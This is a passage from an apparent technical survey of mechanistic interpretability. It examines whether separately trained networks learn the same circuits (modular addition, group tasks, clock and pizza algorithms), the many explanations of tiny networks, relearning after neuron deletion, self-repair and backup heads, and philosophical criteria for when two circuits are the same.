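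The neurons in these networks together cover all 11 possible frequencies, so different runs learn the same set. Each frequency has about 46 neurons on average, with phases spread almost evenly around the circle. Most neurons should therefore have a close counterpart in another run, much as in a very large family of curve detectors, and matching units should work well. Matching fails when runs learn only some of the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that this happens when the network has a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer. The number of frequencies then grows only with the logarithm of p. The training method can also affect how many frequencies a network relies on. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used p = 31, the standard network and one with a modified learning rule both relied on their leading frequencies, but the modified network spread that reliance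 over more of them.

He and colleagues trained dense networks, but their result suggests what would happen if a pruned network were retrained. If its surviving weights are reset to their original starting values, a unit should tend to return to its old frequency, although deleting most of the weights changes how much of each frequency is present at the start. With new starting weights, a unit would reliably return to its old frequency only if the mask made that frequency easier to learn than the others. Testing this would take little compute, and a Fourier transform of each unit's weights would give its frequency without any matching.

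### From addition to rearrangements

Modular addition is a group, a set with a suitable rule for combining any two of its elements. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. They also ran 50 seeds on S₅.

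They proposed that all these networks use one algorithm, based on what mathematicians call representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, meaning ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. The score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), so the wave algorithm is a special case. Each frequency is an *irreducible* representation, one that doesn't split into smaller ones.

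S₅ has six nontrivial irreducible representations. The main S₅ network learned two of them: the one-dimensional sign representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional standard representation. Of its 128 hidden neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven belonged to the sign representation, and two were always off. Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

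Across the 50 seeds, networks most often learned two representations, usually these two, but some learned others or more than two. None learned the six-dimensional one. Relabelling the inputs can account for differences in a single frequency in modular addition, but it can't account for the differences here, because no relabelling turns a one-dimensional representation into a four-dimensional one.

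Chughtai and colleagues call this *weak universality*. All the networks learn solutions from one family, but which solutions they learn, how many, and in what order vary with the seed. These results count against *strong universality*, the claim that similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits. Studying one network can therefore reveal the family, but not which of its solutions another network will learn.

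Chughtai and colleagues saw that networks tended to learn lower-dimensional representations first, with exceptions, so the choice isn't completely arbitrary. According to the theory in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), this bias is slight when a network combines two elements and much stronger for longer sequences, which would explain why it was hard to see. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, in its setting, each neuron almost surely settles on a single nontrivial irreducible representation for any finite group. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the probability that a network will learn a given representation as an open problem.

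### A rival account of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) repeated the S₅ experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. In their account, most neurons each check one fact about the answer, such as whether the combined rearrangement takes object 5 to place 1.

Two rearrangements in sequence take object 5 to place 1 exactly when the first takes object 5 to some place m and the second takes whatever is at m to place 1. The neuron adds two numbers, one for the place where the first rearrangement sends object 5 (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5) and one for the place from which the second fills place 1 (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The sum is zero only if the two places match. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out object 5 ending up in place 1. ReLU turns negative sums into zero as well, so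 a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. The 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any rearrangement.

The rearrangements that take object 5 to place 1 form a *coset*, a shifted copy of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one). Other neurons use cosets of other subgroups. Across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the activations of over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons without this reduced variation lowered accuracy in only two of the 128 S₅ networks, to 99% and 98%.

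The most informative experiment replaced ReLU with the absolute value. If the neurons check whether two numbers cancel, this should help, because ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, while the absolute value is zero only when the numbers cancel. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argue that this result doesn't follow from the matrix-multiplication account. They also found no matrices in the weights except the one-dimensional sign representation. They proved that counting shared cosets produces output scores that correlate with the traces in Chughtai and colleagues' formula, so that correlation can't distinguish the two accounts.

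The choice of account can determine whether two runs count as having the same circuit. For one subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, the neurons' activity was concentrated on one irreducible representation in some runs and on a different one in others. These are different circuits under Chughtai and colleagues' account, but Stander and colleagues found that they behave identically. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from how researchers listed the possible solutions.

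*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both accounts had missed much of the networks' internal structure. It combines them into one explanation and tests it by using it to prove guarantees about a network's performance. This worked for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the rest did not fit the explanation. So networks trained from different seeds may not all learn the same algorithm, even on a task this small.

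### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers with p = 59 and found two ways to get from the waves for a and b to an answer. The "clock" algorithm is the one that Nanda and colleagues described, which adds the two angles by multiplying waves. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it, and works out the answer from the direction of that point. The scores for one frequency are:

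| Algorithm | Score for candidate c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) |
| Pizza | \|cos(πk(a−b)/p)\| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) |

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm weak when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. For k = 1 and two numbers 29 apart, the factor is 0.027. Other frequencies put the same two numbers in different positions, so using several frequencies makes up for this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of a pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

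The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in that network's scores for a single circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. Which algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention pattern from constant to ordinary. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm changed sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed a larger share for this change to occur.

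McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a single algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This example uses the factors of 91, which are 7 and 13. A prime p has no such factors, so the networks use approximate groups of numbers instead. With p = 113, a neuron of frequency 16 responds most strongly to one number, slightly less to the numbers 7 away from it, less again to those 14 away, and so on. This is because 16 × 7 = 112 is one short of 113, so a step of 7 moves the neuron's wave by only 1/113 of a turn. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the one number in all the groups.

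To test this, they trained ordinary networks and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers, under many settings. First-layer neurons in all of them were close to single waves in a and b. In ordinary networks, replacing the neurons in every layer with fitted waves of this form kept accuracy at 100%. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough for a good margin. For p = 113, by their formula, six random frequencies have a 90% chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score.

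Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the two architectures learn geometrically equivalent representations and that the clock and pizza are not really different circuits. They group all the neurons that share a representation, study the shape that the group's activations trace out, and compare hundreds of circuits.

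McCracken and colleagues' argument is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' measurements, because one general method can have several detailed versions. But a sufficiently general description fits almost any solution, so agreement at that level is weak evidence that two networks work alike. The extra factor in the pizza score provides a more specific test. If one network's scores depend strongly on a − b and another's do not, the two networks have different weaknesses, whether or not they share an algorithm.

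Some networks may fit neither description. Zhong and colleagues tested the transformers that solved the task for circular embeddings, and only 34% of the one-layer models and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed. The test was strict and may have rejected networks whose main directions mix several circles.

### Many explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether more careful work on a network eventually leaves only one explanation, which could settle disputes like those over addition and S₅. They used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

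They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models. One starts by looking for circuits, so they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept those that gave the right answer for every input. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 536 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

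The other strategy begins with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The test copies those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms tested this way passed perfectly. Together they fitted in 159 different places, each of which counts as a separate explanation.

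Many of the labellings differ less than one might expect from these totals. In one pair listed in the paper, the output neuron is labelled either "not A" or "B and not A", where A and B are the values of the two neurons before it. The labels disagree only when A and B are both 0, which no input to the network produces. An experimenter could set both neurons to 0 and see which label is correct. The 85 circuits differ more substantially, because they use different parts of the network.

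Several changes reduced the number of explanations, but none reliably left just one:

- Testing the effects of copied activations was quite selective. In another XOR network, only four of 56 candidate formulas passed.
- Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.
- Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of labellings.
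- Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single one out, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other strategy. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. The medians are underestimates, because for this comparison Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

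One suggestion is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of how this could help. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone reproduces the behaviour, and so does B alone, so two circuits tie for smallest. Setting A to 0 in the real network doesn't change the output, because B still carries the input, but a circuit containing only A would then always output 0. Testing each node this way rules out both one-node circuits and leaves the one with both nodes.

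### From toy networks to language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

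Other results suggest limits to this freedom. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so some apparent alternatives may not be equally good explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

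We can't infer from the counts in tiny networks how many explanations a large model would have. More neurons increased the number of explanations, while more tasks reduced it, and a language model has far more of both than any network that Méloux and colleagues studied. They also counted explanations of one trained network at a time, so the variety they found, like that in Drori's repeated searches on a single model, doesn't show that another seed would produce a different mechanism.

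The studies of modular addition compare seeds, but they depend on knowing the task's symmetries. Multiplying every number by 36 turns each correct sum into another correct sum, whereas swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout a body of text would change which words usually follow which. Language probably has few exact symmetries. It may have approximate ones that nobody has thought to look for, so two runs could seem unrelated until someone found the right relabelling.

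The wave solution also appears outside toy networks. Goodfire's *neural geometry* (2026) reports a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. Decimal notation probably makes some periods, such as 10, more useful than others, so separate training runs of a language model may learn the same frequencies more often than networks trained on addition modulo 113 do.

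## Removing units and training again

Separate training runs can put similar features on different units, but comparing them doesn't show whether a trained network can move a feature it already has. Researchers can test this by deleting the units that carry the feature and training the rest. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) applies this test to three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2.

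They first trained each model to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. To find the neurons that distinguished place names from other words, they calculated for each neuron

|mean activation on place names − mean activation on other words|

and ranked the neurons by the result. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the remaining neurons on the same task for eight more epochs. The table gives average F1 scores over three runs. F1 goes from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of names that it finds.

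| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT scored close to zero just after the deletion but regained nearly all of its performance within two epochs of retraining. The surviving neurons must therefore have learned the task during those epochs.

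The evidence that the deletion targeted place names is weaker. DistilBERT got worse at recognizing every kind of name after half of its neurons were removed. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half did more damage than removing the half selected for place names, which suggests that the selected neurons were not especially important to the task. After retraining, DistilGPT2 performed better than it had before the deletion, probably because the original had trained for only three epochs. Training an intact copy for eight more epochs would show how much of the recovery came from additional training alone.

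### Which neurons took over

After retraining, neurons that responded to place names were more common in the middle of the models. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of these neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. Lo and colleagues found a similar shift in DistilGPT2, but in GPT-2 the neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

Some of this shift may come from the measure, which scores each neuron by its rank. If we delete the top 500 of a model's 1,000 neurons, the neuron that ranked 501st becomes first, and its score rises from about 0.5 to 1 even if its weights haven't changed. Many of the deleted neurons were in the last layer, so earlier layers could seem to gain the concept without learning anything. Comparing the surviving neurons' ranks just after deletion with their ranks after retraining would avoid this problem.

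The words that activate a neuron most strongly are better evidence that it has changed. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to "Wilcox", "Clintons", "Navarro", "Peterson" and "Wallis". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Straits", "Town", "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague". Another neuron had "Bronze" and "Egyptian" among its top five words before the deletion. Both were still there after eight epochs, but the neuron also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues concluded that a neuron can combine its old concept with the relearned one.

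They also suggested that the neurons that took over were "primed" because they already represented something similar. The first of these neurons fits this, since surnames and place names are both proper names. To test the idea more widely, they compared the average word vector of each neuron's top words before and after retraining. In DistilBERT, the two averages tended to be highly similar for neurons that responded strongly to place names.

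In DistilGPT2, however, most neurons had a high similarity whether or not they responded to place names. When Lo and colleagues repeated the DistilBERT experiment with people's names, the average similarity fell from 0.93 in the first layer to 0.04 in the last, yet the last layer's neurons responded most distinctively to people's names after retraining. They warn against drawing a definite link between a neuron's similarity and its response to the removed concept. The similarity measure also gives a perfect score to any neuron that doesn't change, whatever it represents. Comparing each neuron's original top words with the removed concept would be more direct.

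### Retraining without deletion

When the original units stay in the network, they can regain their old roles. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) showed this in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, using a circuit that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small in 2022. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that appears only once. Some of its attention heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the other name to the output.

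Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". They measured its preference for the right name as a difference in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. After five epochs the preference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, and head 9 in layer 9, normally a name mover, was promoting the repeated name. They then trained the model on correct sentences, and this head went back to copying the right name. The other heads also recovered their roles, as did the heads of a second circuit, which completes dates.

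The corrupted weights probably still contained much of the old circuit, so repairing it took less change than building the same function on other heads. But new heads can also join an intact circuit. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the original model on correct sentences, head 10 in layer 10 changed from a backup to a name mover, and its direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

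Research on machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop using certain knowledge, also suggests that removed abilities leave traces. According to *BLUR* (2025), fine-tuning an unlearned model on even loosely related text restores some of the knowledge, and closer overlap with the unlearned material restores more. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that storing the weights at lower precision did not restore the knowledge, so recovery seems to require further training. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the main directions of a model's internal representations recovered easily after unlearning, while changes to minor directions lasted longer.

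If a model recovers a fact from text that doesn't contain it, something about the fact must have survived in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the natural control, a model never trained on the unwanted material, which ideally should not recover it. Lo and colleagues had no such control, and they retrained their models on text full of labelled place names. The fast recovery could therefore come from the new training, traces in the surviving neurons, or both. Resetting the surviving neurons to new random weights and training them for the same two epochs would help separate these explanations.

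### Compensation without training

A network can also keep working after losing a component, even if its weights don't change. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could still draw dogs after the researchers switched off all 14 neurons they had identified for "dog", but switching off 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style. The search for dog neurons may have missed some, or other neurons may have carried enough information about dogs to draw them.

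The evidence of redundancy is clearer for induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a small transformer with several of them. The strongest head alone was about 98% accurate, and so were the other heads together without it. Several different heads could also learn the task well when each was the only one active from the start of training, so the task needs an induction head but not a particular one.

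In *self-repair*, later components change their output when an earlier one is removed, within a single pass through the network. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two numbers. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, leaving aside its influence on later components. The change in logit after removing the head also includes the response of those components. The amount of self-repair is then

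self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers one at a time from a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's score (its logit), lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause of such backups.

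Removing a component can therefore make it look much less important than it is. When 70% of the lost effect is restored, a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit seems to add only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text, but it is incomplete and varies widely from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after they removed a head that had been contributing to it. They think circuit searches will still find the most important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest, but may wrongly include or exclude borderline ones.

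The name-mover circuit is an extreme case. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed its three main name movers, and the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much damage removing each head did, first with the name movers present and then with them gone. They ranked heads by how much the damage grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was only 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing.

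### Backups and counterweights

Some apparent self-repair happens even though no other component takes over the removed component's function. One cause is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its output. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which one head directly contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if normalisation then scales everything up by 2%, the result is 14.79, a drop of only 0.21. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

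Another cause is a later component that was partly cancelling the effect of the one removed. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the other 0.7 looks like repair. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair in the models they studied to small sets of neurons that behave this way.

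Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They asked models from four families whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then reduced the signal from those neurons in steps, instead of removing it all at once. A dormant backup would contribute nothing until the signal fell below some level, but the contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line:

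E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constant "own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is the strength of its response. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the main neurons but opposes them less as they weaken. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

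Almost all of this evidence comes from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They also tested the name-mover circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. But a head can oppose the name movers in one situation and copy names as they do in another. Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads copying names in other text, and the backups also began to copy names in this task when given the input that the name movers normally get.

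Components often oppose each other in ordinary processing too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*) found that in five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. If a layer were removed, the next layer would no longer reverse part of its output, and this change could look like self-repair. But GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain the name-mover backups.

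The network has not relearned anything whether a component is a backup or a counterweight, but the difference affects what counts as the circuit. A counterweight is already part of how the intact network works, but a search for components that help the task would miss it. A true backup is a second way to do the same job, and the network may have had both ways all along.

### Circuits that change during ordinary training

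Units can exchange roles during training even if nobody removes any. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost this role at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", also lost its role while a head in another layer improved at it. The model's performance remained stable.

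Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They divided the name-mover circuit into three steps and, at each checkpoint, identified the heads that performed each one. For each step, they calculated

effect of altering the identified heads / effect of altering all heads that could influence the step

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these ratios stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed. They were above 70% for the final step, which produces the answer, and mostly above 50% for the other steps.

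This is good evidence that the overall algorithm stayed the same while the heads changed. However, the test is coarse because it re-identifies heads by type at each checkpoint. It would detect a different type of head taking over, but might miss a new name mover that finds the right name in a different way. Heads of the same type can even have opposite effects in different models. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared, work against the right answer in GPT-2 but help in Pythia, where they mainly lower the score of the wrong name.

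Later studies found similar turnover in other circuits. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B initially contributed most to matching verbs to their subjects, but a head in layer 13 later became more important. None of the study's models had the same top three heads at training step 2,000 as at step 143,000. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the set of induction heads also changed in three models with about a billion parameters or more, long after the models had learned the task. The set of attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token, did not change.

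Turnover is not universal. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports preliminary observations that induction heads kept their role throughout training in a model with only 14 million parameters. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tended to keep more of the same circuit components over time, so the stability in the small model may not be due to heads having less room to exchange roles. The studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't settle how turnover depends on size.

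### The same mechanism on new units, or a new mechanism?

When a feature returns on other units, the network may have moved the old mechanism or learned a new one that does the same job. Tigges and colleagues' results support the first explanation for the name-mover circuit, because the same sequence of steps remained important while the heads changed. Lo and colleagues' results fit either explanation. A model can recognise "Delhi" as a place from the word itself or from the preceding words "flew to", and both methods could give the same F1 score.

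Lo and colleagues also found some evidence that a family can return only in part. In another experiment, they removed the DistilBERT neurons most associated with the United States, Mexico and Canada, and the broader concept of North America recovered only weakly. A good overall score after retraining could hide such gaps, so a comparison should cover many types of place, including rare ones.

Researchers could test whether the new units get their information from the same sources as the removed ones. For a new name mover head, they could alter the output of the S-inhibition heads and let the change reach only that name mover. If it then copies the wrong name, it probably relies on the same signal as the head it replaced. For a new place-name neuron, they could change either the word itself or the surrounding words and see which affects the neuron more.

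Two heads can read different information from the same source. In the sentence about Mark and Rebecca, the S-inhibition heads could steer the name mover away from the name "Mark" or away from the first name in the sentence. One could test this by running the model on "When Rebecca and Mark went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" and copying the S-inhibition heads' output into the run on the original sentence. If the signal encodes the name, the model should still answer "Rebecca". If it encodes the position, the copied signal should steer the model away from the second name, and it should now answer "Mark". If an old and a new name mover respond differently to this swap, they use different intermediate variables, even if both answer every ordinary sentence correctly.

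Unusual inputs can reveal differences between the original and retrained models without access to their units. An invented place in "She flew to Brindlemoor" tests whether a model uses context, and "Paris Hilton laughed" tests whether it labels "Paris" as a place even when the name refers to a person. If the model made the same mistakes before the deletion and after retraining, that would support the idea that the mechanism moved to other units. Further training changes some mistakes even without a deletion, so the comparison also needs an intact copy that trains for just as long.

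The bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model would suit this kind of test. It averages opening brackets on channel 1249, so it fails on long nested lists. One could delete that channel and train the model on ordinary code until it closes short lists correctly again. If a head then writes the same average to another channel and long lists still cause errors, the algorithm has moved to a new unit. If the retrained model handles long lists correctly, it has probably learned a different way to track depth.

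## What "the same circuit" can mean

When a deleted mechanism comes back on another channel, two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the same circuit returned, because they use different standards for what counts as the same. Five such standards were introduced at the start: same unit, same up to reordering, same feature family, same algorithm and same input-output behaviour.

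### Types, tokens and realisations

In 1906 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce observed that a page of English usually has about twenty *the*s, although the language has only one word "the". He called the word a type and its occurrences tokens. Two training runs produce two token circuits, so asking whether they are the same circuit means asking whether they belong to the same type. They can share one type but not another. Even "channel 379 of InceptionV1" names a type, since anyone who downloads the network gets another copy of that channel.

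A criterion of identity states when two tokens count as the same type. In Gottlob Frege's 1884 example, two lines have the same direction exactly when they are parallel. This works because parallelism is transitive, meaning that if a is parallel to b and b to c, then a is parallel to c. Similarity is not transitive. Suppose we count two curve families as the same when their preferred orientations differ by at most 10°. If run 2 is offset by 8° from run 1, and run 3 by another 8° in the same direction, then run 1 matches run 2 and run 2 matches run 3, but runs 1 and 3 are 16° apart, so they don't match. Any rule that compares pairs of runs against a threshold has this problem. Testing every run against one fixed standard, such as "every orientation has a detector that responds to it", avoids it.

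One type can also have tokens built very differently. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state, because an octopus presumably feels pain with a brain quite unlike ours. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. Economists have laws about money, for example, even though shells, banknotes and signed cheques have almost nothing physical in common.

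Critics replied that such examples are too easy to produce. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the examples compare a coarse description of the mind with a fine description of the brain, and that the contrast fades once both are equally detailed. Lawrence Shapiro proposed in 2000 that two things are different realisations only if they differ in how they do the job. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one qualify because they pull the cork by different means, but two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not. By this test, a curve detector moved to another channel is still the same realisation, while counting brackets and averaging them are different realisations.

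### Units, reorderings and families

The view that a mechanism is a particular unit with its particular weights has roots in neuroscience. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) connects early work on single artificial neurons to the "neuron doctrine", which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Few researchers would defend this view as an account of what recurs between training runs, but anyone who labels a neuron or edits a weight relies on it. The view is especially useful for interventions, because nobody can switch off a family of features without deciding which weights in which model to change.

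The main objection to identifying a circuit by the addresses of its units is that renumbering the units of an ordinary network changes every address and nothing else. The rule would therefore count two networks as different even though they compute the same thing in the same way. This objection is weaker for a pruned network, where the mask restricts each channel's inputs and so affects what the channel can easily compute. Sharkey and colleagues raise a second objection, that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things.

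We can count two circuits as the same if they differ only in the order of their units, which ignores the units' arbitrary numbering and keeps everything else. Entezari and colleagues' conjecture about a single basin uses this standard, and Bürgin and colleagues start from a similar picture of ordinary layers. When one circuit is an exact reordering of the other, the rule is as clear as Frege's, and it provably ignores only differences that don't matter.

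Separately trained networks almost never meet the exact version, and the approximate version needs a threshold. The criterion also treats a circuit as different if one of its units is split into two copies. A defender can also permit splitting, rescaling and rotation of the residual stream, all of which preserve the network's function in the right architecture. This extension is principled, but a criterion that permits rotation is no longer about units.

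The periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues hope for would need types defined at the level of the family. The weak universality that Chughtai and colleagues found in group tasks also needs types at this level, because different runs learned different solutions from one family. Family-level types are useful because they separate what the data require of every run, such as detecting curves at all orientations, from accidents such as where each detector is located.

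Whether two networks share a family of features depends on how broadly the family is defined. If "curve detectors" can include units for circles, spirals and rounded corners, nearly any two image classifiers will share the family. Requiring the connections between units to match as well makes the claim much harder to satisfy by accident. For example, a second training run could produce curve detectors for every orientation and still break the rotation rule that links early curve detectors to later ones.

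### When a network implements an algorithm

A fourth group of researchers identifies a mechanism with its algorithm, meaning its intermediate variables and the order in which they affect one another. Tigges and colleagues used this standard when they found that a name-completion circuit kept the same steps after its attention heads had changed. This standard explains why a prediction can still hold after retraining. For example, any model that averages brackets should fail on long nested lists, whichever channel holds the average.

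The most developed account of what it takes to implement an algorithm is *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether both pairs have the same relation, either two matching pairs or two mismatched ones. A natural algorithm has three steps:

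1. B₁ records whether the first pair matches.
2. B₂ records whether the second pair matches.
3. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Suppose a network codes the objects as numbers x₁ to x₄ and has two hidden units that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the first two objects match, and exactly one is positive when they don't, so together they could hold B₁. To test this, we run the network on circle, circle, star, moon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". We then rerun it on the same objects but replace the two units' activations with those from an input that begins circle, square. If the units do hold B₁, this changes B₁ to "no match", so both pairs count as mismatched and the answer should become "yes".

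If the network's answer changes as predicted for all such swaps, including swaps of several variables at once, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω takes i to the corresponding intervention on H, and τ translates the network's state into values of H's variables. In practice, researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Two runs share an algorithm if the same H passes the test in both, even when its variables lie on different units.

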